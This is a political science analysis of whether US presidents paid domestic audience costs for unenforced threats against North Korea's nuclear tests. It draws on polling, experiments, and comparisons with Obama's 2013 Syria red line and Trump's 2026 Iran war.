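Even so, vagueness can't be the whole explanation. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, the penalty for backing down after saying "will not tolerate" was a little under two-thirds of the penalty for backing down from an explicit military commitment. After North Korea defied Bush's "will not tolerate" statement, his approval fell by less than one point on average in the most comparable polls.

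Timing may explain more of the difference than wording does. Participants in the experiment read the promise minutes before they judged the president, while more than three years passed between Bush's promise and the first nuclear test. Snyder and Borghard limit the theory to threats made during a crisis and exclude commitments made well in advance. That limit rules out Bush's 2003 statement but not his warning in June 2006, six days before the missile launches.

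### A public that judged the policy

Snyder and Borghard's most important finding for North Korea is that no dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When Eden gave up at Suez, the Guardian observed that his government had gained credit for stopping a war. Critics on the left attacked him for using force and for lying about his collusion with Israel, not for stopping.

Trump's turn to diplomacy fits this pattern. Approval of his handling of North Korea rose sharply after he agreed to meet Kim Jong Un, even though he had dropped his threats and North Korea still had the weapons he had said it would never get. Some voters may have disapproved of the inconsistency, but many more seem to have been relieved that the two countries were talking. Bush's critics in 2006 also judged the policy rather than its consistency with his earlier statements. Baker and Weldon wanted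 him to open direct talks, which would have taken him further from his 2003 promise.

William Nomikos, who wrote the Duck of Minerva post, reports experimental results that support the same conclusion. Perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. By that logic, a president loses little approval over a North Korean test that voters never expected him to prevent.

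### Reputation, and an opponent who was not listening

People can care about their country's standing whether or not their leader has made a threat. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared confrontations to the game of chicken, in which anyone who publicly declines a challenge has already lost. British newspapers were lamenting Britain's lost prestige at Suez weeks before Eden's ultimatum. By the same reasoning, a North Korean nuclear test embarrasses the United States even without a red line, and drawing one adds little to the embarrassment.

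That is a good reason to expect a small audience cost, but it implies a visible loss from the test itself, and the polls hardly show one. There is also no case for comparison, because all six nuclear tests came after Bush had said that he would not tolerate North Korean weapons. Nobody knows how Americans would have reacted to a test if their presidents had been silent.

Snyder and Borghard's remaining reason is that they doubt opposing authoritarian leaders think about audience costs at all. Khrushchev's aides did not realize that publicly demanding the removal of US missiles from Turkey would make a deal harder for Kennedy. Nasser did pay attention to British politics, but what impressed him was film of a huge antiwar rally in London, after which he cancelled plans to go into hiding.

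The beliefs of North Korea's leaders are even harder to establish, because researchers cannot read their deliberations. After a deadly clash in 1976 over the pruning of a poplar tree in the demilitarized zone between the Koreas, American complaints achieved nothing until the United States made a show of force. One incident is weak evidence, but it suggests that Pyongyang paid more attention to troops than to statements.

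If North Korea did not believe that US presidents are penalized at home for unenforced threats, that would help explain its tests but not why the penalty was small. When an opponent ignores threats, each one is more likely to fail, so the president is exposed to the penalty more often.

### Did sanctions count as keeping the promise?

After every nuclear test the United States obtained new UN sanctions, which let the president say that he had acted. Snyder and Borghard list this among the usual ways for leaders to get out of a threat, in which they claim to have carried it out by taking a minor step, such as boycotting the opponent's Olympics. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, saw this option in 1962, when he pointed out that the administration had promised only to act, and that surveillance and a blockade would be action.

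Half-measures do not always reduce audience costs, though. Snyder and Borghard follow Tomz in arguing that using too little force increases a leader's exposure to those costs, and nobody in Britain claimed that the brief landing at Suez had fulfilled the ultimatum. In Lin-Greenberg's experiments, however, sanctions reduced the penalty even after a threat of invasion. North Korea is closer to this case, because only one of the six statements pointed clearly to force.

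The timing of the sanctions gives a rough check on whether voters were waiting for a response. If they were, approval should have dipped between each test and the resolution that followed. In 2006 that interval was five days, too short for polls to measure a dip. In 2016 the two intervals were roughly two to three months, and Obama's approval rose over the year. He condemned each test and promised penalties immediately, which may have satisfied voters, but nothing suggests that they were keeping track of resolutions.

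Congress was. Its own sanctions law of 2016 shows that the existing measures had not satisfied the people who followed the issue most closely.

### Could either party attack the other?

By September 2017 North Korea had tested a nuclear device once under Bush, four times under Obama and once under Trump. Presidents of both parties had failed to stop the tests, so neither party had much to gain by raising the subject. A Democrat who accused Trump of letting North Korea ignore him would have invited the obvious reply that it had ignored Obama too.

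This explanation works less well for 2006. Clinton's agreement had frozen North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, and the first nuclear test took place under Bush. McCain could still blame Clinton, but the Democrats had a reasonable answer and could easily blame Bush. They campaigned on Iraq instead because voters cared far more about it. At least in that year, North Korea's low importance to voters explains the Democrats' restraint better than shared responsibility does.

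Later challengers such as Romney and Biden raised North Korea, but neither promised to carry out the threats that earlier presidents had abandoned. A challenger who accuses a president of bluffing is soon asked whether he would have gone to war himself.

### Do partisans excuse their own leader?

Party loyalty could remove the penalty even if the president offers no excuse. His supporters forgive him, and his opponents have no support to withdraw. Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, argued in 2018 that a polarized public might therefore impose no audience costs.

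In *A Polarized Audience in South Korea and Its Impact on North Korea Policy* (2022), Park applied the idea to Yoon Suk-yeol, the conservative who had just won South Korea's closest presidential election. As a candidate, Yoon had said that a pre-emptive strike was the only way to stop a North Korean nuclear attack. Conservatives welcomed the statement and progressives called it irresponsible. Park expected Yoon's supporters to excuse him if he backed down, which would encourage the North to test him but also leave him freer to change course.

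South Korea is a useful comparison because its people cannot ignore the North. If a South Korean president failed to carry out a clear threat and suffered no political damage at home, partisanship would be a better explanation than indifference. But Park acknowledges that his claim was untested, since neither side had yet backed down. When Yoon left office in 2025, after declaring martial law, the nuclear test that Park was waiting for had not happened. Park also thinks partisan protection may weaken over time, because supporters who get used to a hard line may object to even the smallest concession.

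The comparison is also imperfect because South Korean parties disagree about North Korea policy itself, while Park thinks Americans are less divided over foreign affairs. The US evidence that partisans forgive their own leader is mixed. Republicans overwhelmingly trusted Trump on North Korea, but those in the experiment by Evers, Fisher and Schaaf still penalized him for backing down. Independents have no party leader to excuse, and they make up enough of the electorate that a large loss of their support would have shown in Trump's overall rating.

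### The best case for the theory

Trachtenberg took leaders' caution about making clear threats as evidence against audience cost theory, but Slantchev argues that it supports the theory. If leaders avoid clear threats because they don't want public opinion to constrain them, they must expect the public to punish them for backing down. Presidents who called North Korean tests unacceptable without saying what they would do may have been avoiding the penalty that Fearon described. If so, their vague language is evidence for the theory, and the lack of public reaction in polls shows that the precaution worked.

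He also sees a contradiction in Trachtenberg's argument, because opponents have no reason to ignore public commitments that bind leaders, and leaders have no reason to avoid commitments that are worthless. But leaders can have good reason to avoid making a threat that opponents would ignore. As in the earlier numerical example, an audience cost can be large enough to deter a leader from bluffing but too small to make him fight, especially against a nuclear-armed state. An opponent who knows this can safely ignore his threat.

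Kennedy's remark shows that a president can regret drawing a red line, but no comparable remark is known about the North Korea statements. The reasons presidents gave in public were diplomatic, such as Bush's remark that clear goals helped to rally other governments. Slantchev himself accepts that clear threats have other drawbacks, because they may provoke an attack or make it harder for the opponent to give way. Any of these motives could produce the same vague wording.

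Presidents' behaviour is partial evidence of whether they feared being caught out, because a leader with that fear would be reluctant to repeat a promise he expected to break. Bush kept repeating his 2003 wording and reaffirmed it after North Korea's first nuclear test, so he evidently saw little danger in the general declaration. He may still have feared making an explicit one, which he never did.

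The theory may also not apply to most of these statements. Slantchev notes that it does not cover crises in which neither side's tactics risked war. None of the five general declarations on North Korea mentioned force, and Bush made his 2003 promise while committing himself to peaceful means. Only "fire and fury" was a threat of force made during a confrontation.

Fearon's definition includes implicit threats, which adds several more tests of the theory, all with little visible penalty. The record therefore counts against the theory under his definition but barely bears on it under the narrower one.

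### The statistical evidence

Studies of many disputes have supported the theory more than case studies have. Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, tested Fearon's predictions on data about militarized disputes and political systems and found strong support for his model. They also found that relative military strength affects who wins, whereas Fearon's model predicted that it would not once a crisis was under way. Snyder and Borghard cite a later review by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, who found that the datasets used in this and similar studies contain many cases in which no leader made a relevant threat.

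Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates audience costs from countries' behavior instead of using democracy as a stand-in for them. In its model, two countries choose every month between peace, a threat or show of force, and an attack. A country incurs its audience cost when it quits a dispute while the other side carries on. The estimates are the audience costs that make the recorded choices of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007 most likely.

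The method allowed for rewards as well as costs for backing down, but it estimated a cost for every country. Democracies had larger costs on average than autocracies. Counting each pair of countries once from each side, raising a country's cost made it less likely to back down in 78 percent of cases and made its opponent more likely to back down in 75 percent. Higher costs for both countries made peace more likely in 80 percent of pairs. This is good evidence that something discourages governments from backing down in disputes.

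Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model offers limited evidence that voters punish empty words, because it does not specify where the audience cost comes from, and a country can incur that cost without having made a public threat. They also warn that their numbers cannot be compared with approval ratings. A president who only called a nuclear test unacceptable would probably not be recorded in the data as making a threat.

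Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that democracies with more international rivals had smaller audience costs. South Korea's were moderate for an advanced democracy and close to North Korea's. They suggest that voters who live under constant threat give their leaders more freedom to avoid a destructive war, though they add that South Korea's military dependence on the United States could also explain its result. Americans are much further from danger, but they too have had decades to see North Korea as a hostile state that no president has managed to control.

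Another result casts some doubt on the idea that presidents spoke vaguely out of fear. In 81 percent of cases, a larger audience cost made a country more likely to start a dispute, because its opponent expected it to stand firm. A president with a strong domestic audience could then gain by speaking plainly, but US presidents rarely did so with North Korea. Either the penalty was small, or war would have been so destructive that no penalty could make the threat believable.

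### Trump's threats in 2017

Trump made the clearest threat, so his case is the most likely to show audience costs. In *This is how Trump should use brinksmanship with North Korea*, a 2017 opinion article in The Hill, the political scientist Albert Wolf argued that statements such as Trump's talk of a possible "major, major conflict" had tied his hands, and that he might lose support if he backed down. Wolf suggested that Trump could avoid this by giving a plausible explanation and appealing to Americans' weariness with foreign wars after Iraq.

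Trump then went further with his "fire and fury" threat. North Korea tested a nuclear device within a month, and his approval did not visibly fall. Any belligerence cost, meaning public disapproval of making the threat at all, would have appeared in August, when he made it, but the Washington Post-ABC polls of July and August show no loss either.

Trump's case rules out the simple explanation that presidents avoided audience costs only because they never said anything definite. It is weaker evidence against a more careful version, that their statements left room for interpretation. Trump's literal condition was that North Korea make no more threats, he set no date, and "fire and fury" could mean many things. He never used the explanation that Wolf recommended, but by mid-2018 he had a better one. North Korea had stopped its nuclear and long-range tests and Kim had met him, so a sympathetic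 voter could conclude that the threat had worked and that Trump had never backed down.

### Which explanations can the record separate?

The conditions that might have protected presidents were present together at nearly every nuclear test.

| Possible protection | Bush, 2006 | Obama, 2009–2016 | Trump, September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Yes | Partly; he promised punishment | Hardly |
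| New UN sanctions | After 5 days | After 18 to 82 days | After 8 days |
| Earlier failure by the other party | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Critics mostly demanding that he carry out the threat | No | No; some wanted tougher sanctions | No |

The evidence best supports the view that voters judged the policy and its results. This view fits all three presidents and Suez, and it explains how Trump could gain support while abandoning a threat. Vague wording probably helped Bush and Obama, but Trump did well with little of it. Shared responsibility plausibly gave extra protection by 2017 but little in 2006. Partisan loyalty may have softened the reaction to Trump, but the best experiment on the question found no sign of this effect.

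The record cannot show how much sanctions mattered, because every nuclear test led to them. It also cannot show whether presidents chose vague words out of fear of voters, fear of war or ordinary diplomatic caution. No president has promised a specific military response to a nuclear test and then done nothing at all, so there is no clear case for measuring audience costs.

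## Would enforcing the statements have cost more at home?

Presidents suffered little political damage at home for leaving their red lines on North Korea unenforced, and the evidence suggests that enforcing them would have hurt them more. In most surveys since 2006, fewer than half of Americans have backed an attack on North Korea. The closest example of a president enforcing such a line is Donald Trump's war against Iran, which began in February 2026. Eight months later his party lost both houses of Congress, and Trump partly blamed the war.

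### Did Americans want to attack North Korea?

The answer depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In July 2006, just after the missile launches that George W. Bush had called unacceptable, Gallup asked Americans to choose between four responses. Seventy-two percent chose diplomacy and sanctions, 10 percent chose doing nothing, 9 percent chose air or missile strikes, and 3 percent chose invasion.

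After the first nuclear test that October, CNN asked instead whether the United States should take military action if diplomacy and economic pressure failed, and 40 percent said yes and 56 percent said no, according to Newswise (2006), which distributes research news. Oneindia's *US military option on NKorea opposed* (2006) reports that a Reuters/Zogby poll found 35 percent of likely voters in favour of military action to stop the weapons programme.

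Pollsters asked about North Korea far more often in 2017. That summer the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2017), which has surveyed Americans on foreign policy since 1974, asked separately about airstrikes and ground troops. Marist Poll's *Americans Oppose Military Action Against North Korea* comes from the week after Trump's "fire and fury" threat, and YouGov's *71% of Americans support negotiations, while 50% support military action* comes from the weekend of the September nuclear test. The later figures are from two more Chicago Council reports, *Americans Positive on South Korea Despite Trump's Views on Alliance* (2020) and Friedhoff's *Americans Ready to Engage North Korea, Continue to Support US-South Korea Ties* (2025).

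| Date | Pollster | Option | In favour | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Gallup | Air or missile strikes, one of four choices | 9% | – | – |
| October 2006 | CNN | Military action if diplomacy fails | 40% | – | – |
| October 2006 | Reuters/Zogby | Military action to stop the weapons programme | 35% | – | – |
| June–July 2017 | Chicago Council on Global Affairs | Airstrikes on nuclear production sites | 40% | 54% | 33% |
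| June–July 2017 | Chicago Council on Global Affairs | Troops to destroy nuclear sites | 28% | 37% | 24% |
| August 2017 | Marist Poll | Airstrikes, one of several choices | 11% | – | – |
| September 2017 | YouGov | Military action to end the weapons programme | 50% | 72% | 38% |
| September 2017 | Gallup | Military action if peaceful means fail | 58% | 82% | 37% |
| September 2017 | Washington Post-ABC News | Bombing military targets | 39% | – | – |
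| July 2020 | Chicago Council on Global Affairs | Airstrikes on nuclear production sites | 29% | 39% | 20% |
| July 2020 | Chicago Council on Global Affairs | Troops to destroy nuclear sites | 24% | – | – |
| July 2025 | Chicago Council on Global Affairs | Military action to force North Korea to give up its weapons | 32% | 40% | 30% |

The party figures for 2020 come from Friedhoff's *Americans Have "Three Cannots" on North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*. His 2017 figures are a point or two higher than those in the Council's original release, but the pattern is the same.

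Few people choose force when they have an alternative, but many more accept it as a last resort, and in September 2017 a majority did. But Gallup found that half of Americans still thought sanctions and diplomacy could work. Of these, 43 percent would have backed force if peaceful means failed, compared with 75 percent of those who had given up on diplomacy.

Bombing North Korea for testing a weapon would have been a first strike, since a test is not an attack. Only 23 percent of respondents to the September 2017 Post-ABC poll wanted the United States to strike first, while 67 percent wanted it to attack only if North Korea attacked America or its allies. In the same poll, 69 percent saw a major risk that a first strike would start a larger war in East Asia. These answers are probably a better guide to the reaction Trump would have faced than Gallup's 58 percent.

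The willingness to fight as a last resort also faded with the crisis. In early 2020, 57 percent of respondents to a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey opposed airstrikes if no denuclearization deal could be reached. That July, support for airstrikes on production sites was 29 percent, the lowest the Council had recorded. Support for military action ranged from 24 to 35 percent between 2021 and 2025, though the question Friedhoff reports for those years does not specify a kind of attack, so it is not strictly comparable.

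Trump could have counted on many Republicans to support using force. Between 2003 and 2017, Republican support for force as a last resort rose from 59 to 82 percent in Gallup's polls, while Democratic support slipped from 41 to 37 percent. Gallup thought the Republican rise might reflect Trump's own threats. In a 2019 survey experiment reported by the Japan Times (2019), over a third of Americans said they would back a preventive attack, even a nuclear one, knowing that it would kill about a million civilians. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) reports that support was much higher among the president's supporters and interprets this as a sign of partisanship rather than judgement about American interests.

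A president who attacked would have started with perhaps only a third of the country behind him, or more if he persuaded people that he had tried everything else. Richard Eichenberg, a political scientist at Tufts University, compared support for force in 23 situations over two decades, and North Korea ranked 17th. Across 41 surveys from 1993 to 2003, an average of 45 percent supported force against it, compared with about 65 to 70 percent for Iraq from the 1990s to the 2003 invasion. He estimated that United Nations backing would raise the figure for North Korea to about 55 percent, but thought such backing almost inconceivable. He concluded that threatening or using force was more likely to be "a political liability rather than a political asset".

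Iraq also shows that early public support can do little to protect a president. The invasion started with far more backing than an attack on North Korea has usually had, but it was still the main reason voters turned against Bush's party in 2006.

Americans dislike the alternatives too. In 2020, only 11 percent were willing to accept that North Korea would produce more nuclear weapons, and 55 percent rejected the idea that the United States should learn to live with countries such as North Korea and Iran having them. *Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2025) found that 72 percent were willing in principle to use US troops to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2025, 32 percent supported military action against North Korea, and 76 percent wanted to focus on other problems. A question about a principle leaves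 out the consequences of acting on it. Most voters agreed that the weapons were unacceptable but opposed military action, which may be why presidents could keep calling the weapons unacceptable without using force.

### Iran in 2026, a line that Trump enforced

Trump had long said that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. In June 2025 he ordered the bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites. A survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos, conducted in the days around the attack, found that more Americans opposed it than supported it, though many had no opinion. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign of strikes.

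Trump acted against Iran before it had tested a weapon, to prevent it from crossing the red line, whereas a president who bombed North Korea in October 2006 would have been responding to a test that had already taken place. Trump still gave the red line as his reason. After the midterms he told reporters, "You can't let Iran have a nuclear weapon", according to The Pulse of NH's *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat*, a copy of an ABC News report.

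Trump said on 2 March that the operation was initially projected to last four to five weeks. It was still going on when Americans voted on 3 November. By then the Pentagon had counted 23 US service members dead, 12 of them outside combat, and 865 wounded, according to International Business Times UK's *'The Reason We Lost Is the War'*. US Central Command put the cost at $47.1 billion or more by mid-October. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which much of the world's oil passes through, had pushed up fuel prices.

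Public support was easier to win for force against Iran than for force against North Korea. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* reports that 49 percent supported and 45 percent opposed airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, and only 19 percent would accept a nuclear Iran. Support for the actual war was lower. AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran* reports that only about a third of Americans supported airstrikes on military targets in Iran, and 62 percent opposed sending ground troops. A polling average just before the midterms showed 35.9 percent supporting the war and 56.5 percent opposing it, according to The Blaze's *Iran conflict was 'crucial' factor in Republican rout* (2026).

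The Democrats then won both houses. ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026) projected on 4 November that they would hold 54 Senate seats, a gain of seven. CBS News estimated that they would hold 251 to 268 of the 435 House seats.

The AP Voter Poll, which the research firm SSRS conducted for the Associated Press and other news organizations, combined about 75,000 interviews before the election with about 25,000 at polling places, according to Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026* (2026). ABC's and NBC's figures are so close to the AP's that they seem to come from the same survey, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

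In that survey, 62 percent of voters said the United States had made the wrong decision in using force against Iran (Hindustan Times (2026)). NBC reported that about three-quarters called the war crucial (34 percent) or a major factor (40 percent) in their vote for Congress, while 19 percent called it a minor factor.

Not all of those people were voting against the war. The Blaze reports that Republicans made up 27 percent of voters who called the war crucial and 42 percent of those who called it a major factor, or just over a third of both groups combined. About eight in ten people who voted for a Republican House candidate thought attacking Iran was the right decision, according to Boston 25 News' *Vance tries to distance himself from Iran war after GOP's deep losses*, an AP report. For many of them, the war was probably a reason to vote Republican.

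### Was it the war or the price of fuel?

Vice President JD Vance gave the simplest explanation for the Republican loss the day after the midterms, writing that "the reason we lost is the war" (Scribner 2026, *Vance says the Iran war cost Republicans the midterms*, Axios). He cited a pollster who had asked people who supported Trump in 2024 and were now voting Democratic what would win them back. Nearly all the answers concerned ending the war, the cost of living, putting America first or changing the relationship with Israel. Trump called Vance's message "largely true". He had told Fox News the night before that "part of it was Iran", and said he would do the same again.

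Both men had reasons to say what they did. Vance might run for president in 2028 and had been lukewarm about the war, so blaming it distanced him from an unpopular policy. Trump's version was narrower. He told reporters that the message was largely true because the war "drove the gasoline up a little bit short term". By mid-November Vance also described the political cost as higher gas and energy prices and insisted that he and Trump did not disagree, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Abruptly Changes Tune on Iran War Despite Election Losses*.

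Others thought the war was not the main cause. *Here's What a Review of 50 Midterm Polls Reveals* (Bolt, 2026), on the conservative news site Townhall, attributed the Republican losses to the economy and not to Iran. *Was the Iran War a Top 2026 Midterm Issue?* (Vespa, 2026), on the same site, cited later polling that put the cost of living first. A site sympathetic to the Republicans might prefer that explanation to one that blames the president's decision. But the main voter survey also placed the war well below the cost of living, which 49 percent of respondents called crucial, compared with 34 percent for the war. Government corruption was at 55 percent.

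That ranking does not settle how many votes were lost because of the war, since the war also helped to raise the cost of living. A voter angry about the price of diesel could have been reacting to the war without ever thinking about Iran. Truthdig's *The Straight of Hormuz Midterms* makes this argument and adds that the effects were particularly bad in rural areas, where farmers faced soaring fuel and fertilizer prices. CBS found that voters who worried about affording gasoline were more likely to call the attack a mistake. This fits the argument, but the link could also run the other way, since people who dislike a president tend to report more hardship while he is in office.

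Arab News' *Majority of Americans put prices ahead of Iran war goals* reports on a YouGov survey of 1,000 adults that ended the night before the election. In the survey, 56 percent wanted the government to prioritize avoiding higher prices even if it did not fully meet its military goals, and 22 percent wanted it to pursue those goals even if prices rose. Forty-four percent said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who supported the war, and 13 percent said more likely. Many of the 44 percent were Democrats who would not have voted for a Republican anyway, so independents are a better guide. Among independents, 43 percent said less likely and 5 percent said more likely.

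The war's length may have mattered more than the decision to start it. The same research programme at the Institute for Global Affairs found that strong approval of Trump's handling of Iran fell by 15 points among Republicans between April and August. Vance's switchers wanted to end the war, which is a complaint about its continuing. If it had finished in five weeks with few deaths and a brief rise in oil prices, the election might have looked different. But the war did not need to drag on to be unpopular, because support was also weak for the 2025 bombing, which ended almost as soon as it began.

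Trump had also campaigned against endless wars. *Vance blames election loss on Iran war, relationship with Israel* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, attacked him for starting one in the Middle East after saying he would not. In the terms of the survey experiments, Trump backed in, meaning he entered a conflict after promising to stay out. He could not keep his word on Iranian weapons without breaking his word on new wars, so he could have faced an inconsistency cost either way. The same war might have lost him less support if he had run on confronting Iran.

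The Republicans would probably have lost seats even without a war. The president's party nearly always does in midterm elections, and Trump's approval among voters was 38 percent in early CBS exit polls. Healthcare costs, tariffs and corruption all counted against him. The war very likely made a bad result worse, at least through fuel prices, but no poll can show by how many seats.

The distinction between a decision and its consequences matters less to a president deciding whether to enforce a red line than to a historian. Trump could not order the attack without also accepting the risk of a long war and a closed strait, so both risks counted against acting.

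### Syria in 2013, a line that Obama did not enforce

Barack Obama faced the same choice over Syria and chose differently. In August 2012 he said that if Syria's government moved or used large quantities of chemical weapons, it would cross a red line and change his calculations. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's estimate. On 31 August Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. Neither house had voted on his request when Russia and the United States agreed on 14 September that Syria would surrender its chemical weapons.

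This was a more explicit threat than all but one of the main statements on North Korea. By the time Obama went to Congress, he had named both the consequence and the reason for it. The public did not want him to follow through. In a Gallup poll of 3–4 September, 36 percent favoured military action and 51 percent opposed it. Pew Research Center found that opposition rose from 48 to 63 percent in about a week as Obama made his case for strikes, while support stayed just below 30 percent.

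Obama's overall approval hardly moved. Post-ABC polls put it at 49 percent in July, 47 percent in mid-September, just after the agreement with Russia, and 48 percent in October. The two-point fall was within the margin of error. His rating dropped to 42 percent in November, but the failed launch of the government's health insurance website is a much likelier cause than a threat he had abandoned two months earlier.

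Two-thirds of Americans told Pew that they approved of Obama's decision to put off the strikes on Syria. As Fearon argued at the time, such relief does not prove that the threat did Obama no political harm. There is some sign of harm in the fact that only a little over a third approved of how he had handled Syria, though his critics included people who had wanted strikes, people who had never wanted the threat and people who thought he had been indecisive. Obama could also point to a result, because Syria gave up the stockpile it declared. The discovery that it had kept some weapons came too late to affect these polls.

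Enforcing the same red line later did Trump little political harm. In April 2017, after another sarin attack, he fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. The operation was over in a night, no American died and Syria did not hit back. In a Gallup poll, half of Americans approved of the strike and about four in ten disapproved, and Trump's overall approval stayed at around 40 percent.

### An ordering, not a measurement

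Three cases with so many differences cannot yield a price for each choice.

| | North Korea, 2006–2017 | Syria, 2013 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the president did | Sought sanctions | Threatened strikes, then accepted a deal | Went to war |
| Support for airstrikes beforehand | 40% in mid-2017 | About 30 to 36% | About half |
| US military deaths | None | None | 23 by early November |
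| Effect on fuel prices | None visible | Slight | Large and lasting |
| Allies | South Korea and Japan within range | British parliament voted against joining | Israel fought alongside |
| Opponent's ability to retaliate | Artillery near Seoul, nuclear weapons | Limited | Missiles, and control of a major oil route |
| Visible price at home | Little or no change in approval | Little or no change in approval | Lost both houses, with the war one of several causes |

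The last row also compares two different kinds of evidence, approval ratings around a nuclear test and seats lost in a midterm election. Trump faced voters sooner, eight months into his war, while Obama's retreat came more than a year before the next congressional election.

The cases support a rough ranking of political damage. Backing down over North Korea and Syria did presidents very little damage that polls could detect. A single night of missile strikes against an opponent that did not respond also did Trump very little. A war that lasted for months, killed Americans and raised prices did considerably more, even if fuel prices caused much of it. The ranking would be wrong if voters would have punished Trump just as severely for letting Iran build a bomb. Nobody can rule that out because it did not happen, though North Korea's record is the best reason to doubt it.

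This changes the estimate of *b*, the domestic cost of fighting, which was close to zero in Trager and Vavreck's experiment, where participants read a summary of a war. Iran suggests that *b* can be positive and large once voters have lived through one.

The consequences of attacking North Korea could have ranged from something like the 2017 strike on Syria to something far worse than Iran. A limited strike on a launch site might have been briefly popular if Kim Jong Un had done nothing. But Kim would have decided whether the operation stayed small, and no president could count on his restraint with about half of South Korea's population living in and around Seoul, tens of thousands of US troops stationed in the country and, after 2006, a nuclear-armed opponent.

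## Did Americans get used to North Korean tests?

Americans' concern about North Korea's nuclear programme peaked around the sixth nuclear test, in 2017, rather than after the first in 2006. They did not grow steadily calmer as the tests continued. Concern has since fallen, although about half of Americans still say the programme worries them a great deal. The strongest sign that they got used to tests is from 2022, when North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests and American concern did not rise.

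### What habituation would look like

People habituate to an event when they respond to it less strongly because it has happened before. If Americans had habituated to North Korea's nuclear tests, the first would have alarmed them most and each similar test would have alarmed them less. In laboratory studies, a faded response often returns when the event changes or after a long gap. A test that demonstrated a new weapon could therefore revive public alarm even if people were used to earlier tests.

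Four other explanations could also produce a public that seems indifferent.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Each similar test draws a smaller reaction than the one before |
| People never paid attention | No test draws much reaction, including the first |
| People gave up on a solution | Concern may last, but interest in changing North Korea's behaviour fades |
| People came to see the weapons as deterred | They believe North Korea has the weapons but doubt that it would use them |
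| Other news distracted people | The reaction depends on what else is happening |

### The polls since 2001

Pollsters have measured concern about North Korea in several ways. Gallup asks people to name, in their own words, the one country they consider the "greatest enemy" of the United States. Gallup and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs also each ask whether a list of possible threats to US vital interests over the next ten years are critical, important but not critical, or not important. Gallup's list includes North Korea's development of nuclear weapons, and the Council's includes its nuclear programme. Pew Research Center asks whether that programme is a major threat to the United States. AP-NORC asks how personally concerned people are that it poses a direct threat.

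The early "greatest enemy" figures come from Gallup's *"Axis of Evil" Countries Dominate U.S. Perceptions of Greatest Enemy* (2007). The later ones come mostly from Gallup's running table, with those for 2014 and 2015 from The Diplomat (2016). Gallup's critical-threat results are from Gallup (2024), and the Council's are from Friedhoff. The Pew figures are from Pew Research Center (2017) and two reports by a legal news service, Courthouse News and Courthouse News (2019). The last column is from AP-NORC Center (2026).

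| Year | Greatest enemy (Gallup) | Critical threat (Gallup) | Critical threat (Chicago Council) | Major threat (Pew) | Extremely or very concerned (AP-NORC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2% | – | – | – | – |
| 2005 | 22% | – | – | – | – |
| 2006 | 15% | – | – | – | – |
| 2007 | 18% | – | – | – | – |
| 2008 | 9% | – | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 10% | – | – | – | – |
| 2013 | – | 83% | – | – | – |
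| 2014 | 16% | – | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 15% | – | 55% | – | – |
| 2016 | 16% | – | 60% | – | – |
| 2017 | – | – | 75% | 64% in January, 75% later | – |
| 2018 | 51% | 82% | 59% | – | – |
| 2019 | 14% | 79% | 61% | 53% | 52% |
| 2020 | 12% | – | 52% in January, 51% later | – | 53% |
| 2021 | 9% | 77% | 59% | – | 46% in March, 47% in August |
| 2022 | 6% | 78% | 52% | – | 45% in February, 51% in March |
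| 2023 | 7% | 73% | 52% | – | 51% in February, 54% in November |
| 2024 | 4% | 73% | 52% | – | – |
| 2025 | – | – | 49% | – | 49% |
| 2026 | – | – | – | – | 51% |

Only changes within a column mean much, because the two polls get different results from nearly the same question. In 2024, 73 percent of Gallup's respondents called the weapons a critical threat, compared with 52 percent of the Council's. Gallup interviews people by telephone and the Council surveys them online, which may account for some of the difference.

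The public response to the first nuclear test is the hardest result to explain by habituation. Gallup polled in February 2006 and February 2007, before and after the test, and the share of respondents naming North Korea as the greatest enemy rose from 15 to 18 percent. The margin of error on that change is about four points, so there may have been no rise at all. Alarm could have risen briefly and faded in the four months before the second poll, but the polls show no clear lasting increase.

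A much bigger rise in the share of Americans naming North Korea as the greatest U.S. enemy came before its first nuclear test, from 2 percent in 2001 to 22 percent in 2005. In those years Bush included the North in his "axis of evil" and the freeze on its plutonium production collapsed. The share then halved between 2007 and 2008, which Gallup's *North Korea Drops Out of Top Three U.S. "Enemies"* links to diplomatic agreements over the nuclear programme. American opinion moved more with what governments said to each other than with the first nuclear test.

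The fourth test, in January 2016, also had little effect on public opinion. A month later, Gallup found that 16 percent of Americans named North Korea as the greatest US enemy, one point more than the year before. That put it first on the list, but only because the answers were so divided. Gallup also found that 73 percent considered Russia, China, Iran and North Korea all at least important threats, and thought that people might be struggling to choose among so many.

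Gallup's two questions also measure different things. Almost the same share of Americans called North Korean nuclear weapons a critical threat in 2013 and in 2018, but the share naming the country as the greatest enemy rose from 10 percent in 2012 to 51 percent in 2018. Most people already thought the weapons were dangerous, but the salience of this danger, meaning the attention they gave it compared with others, had increased. A year later, the share naming North Korea as the greatest enemy had fallen to 14 percent, while 79 percent still called its weapons a critical threat.

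### How closely did people follow the tests?

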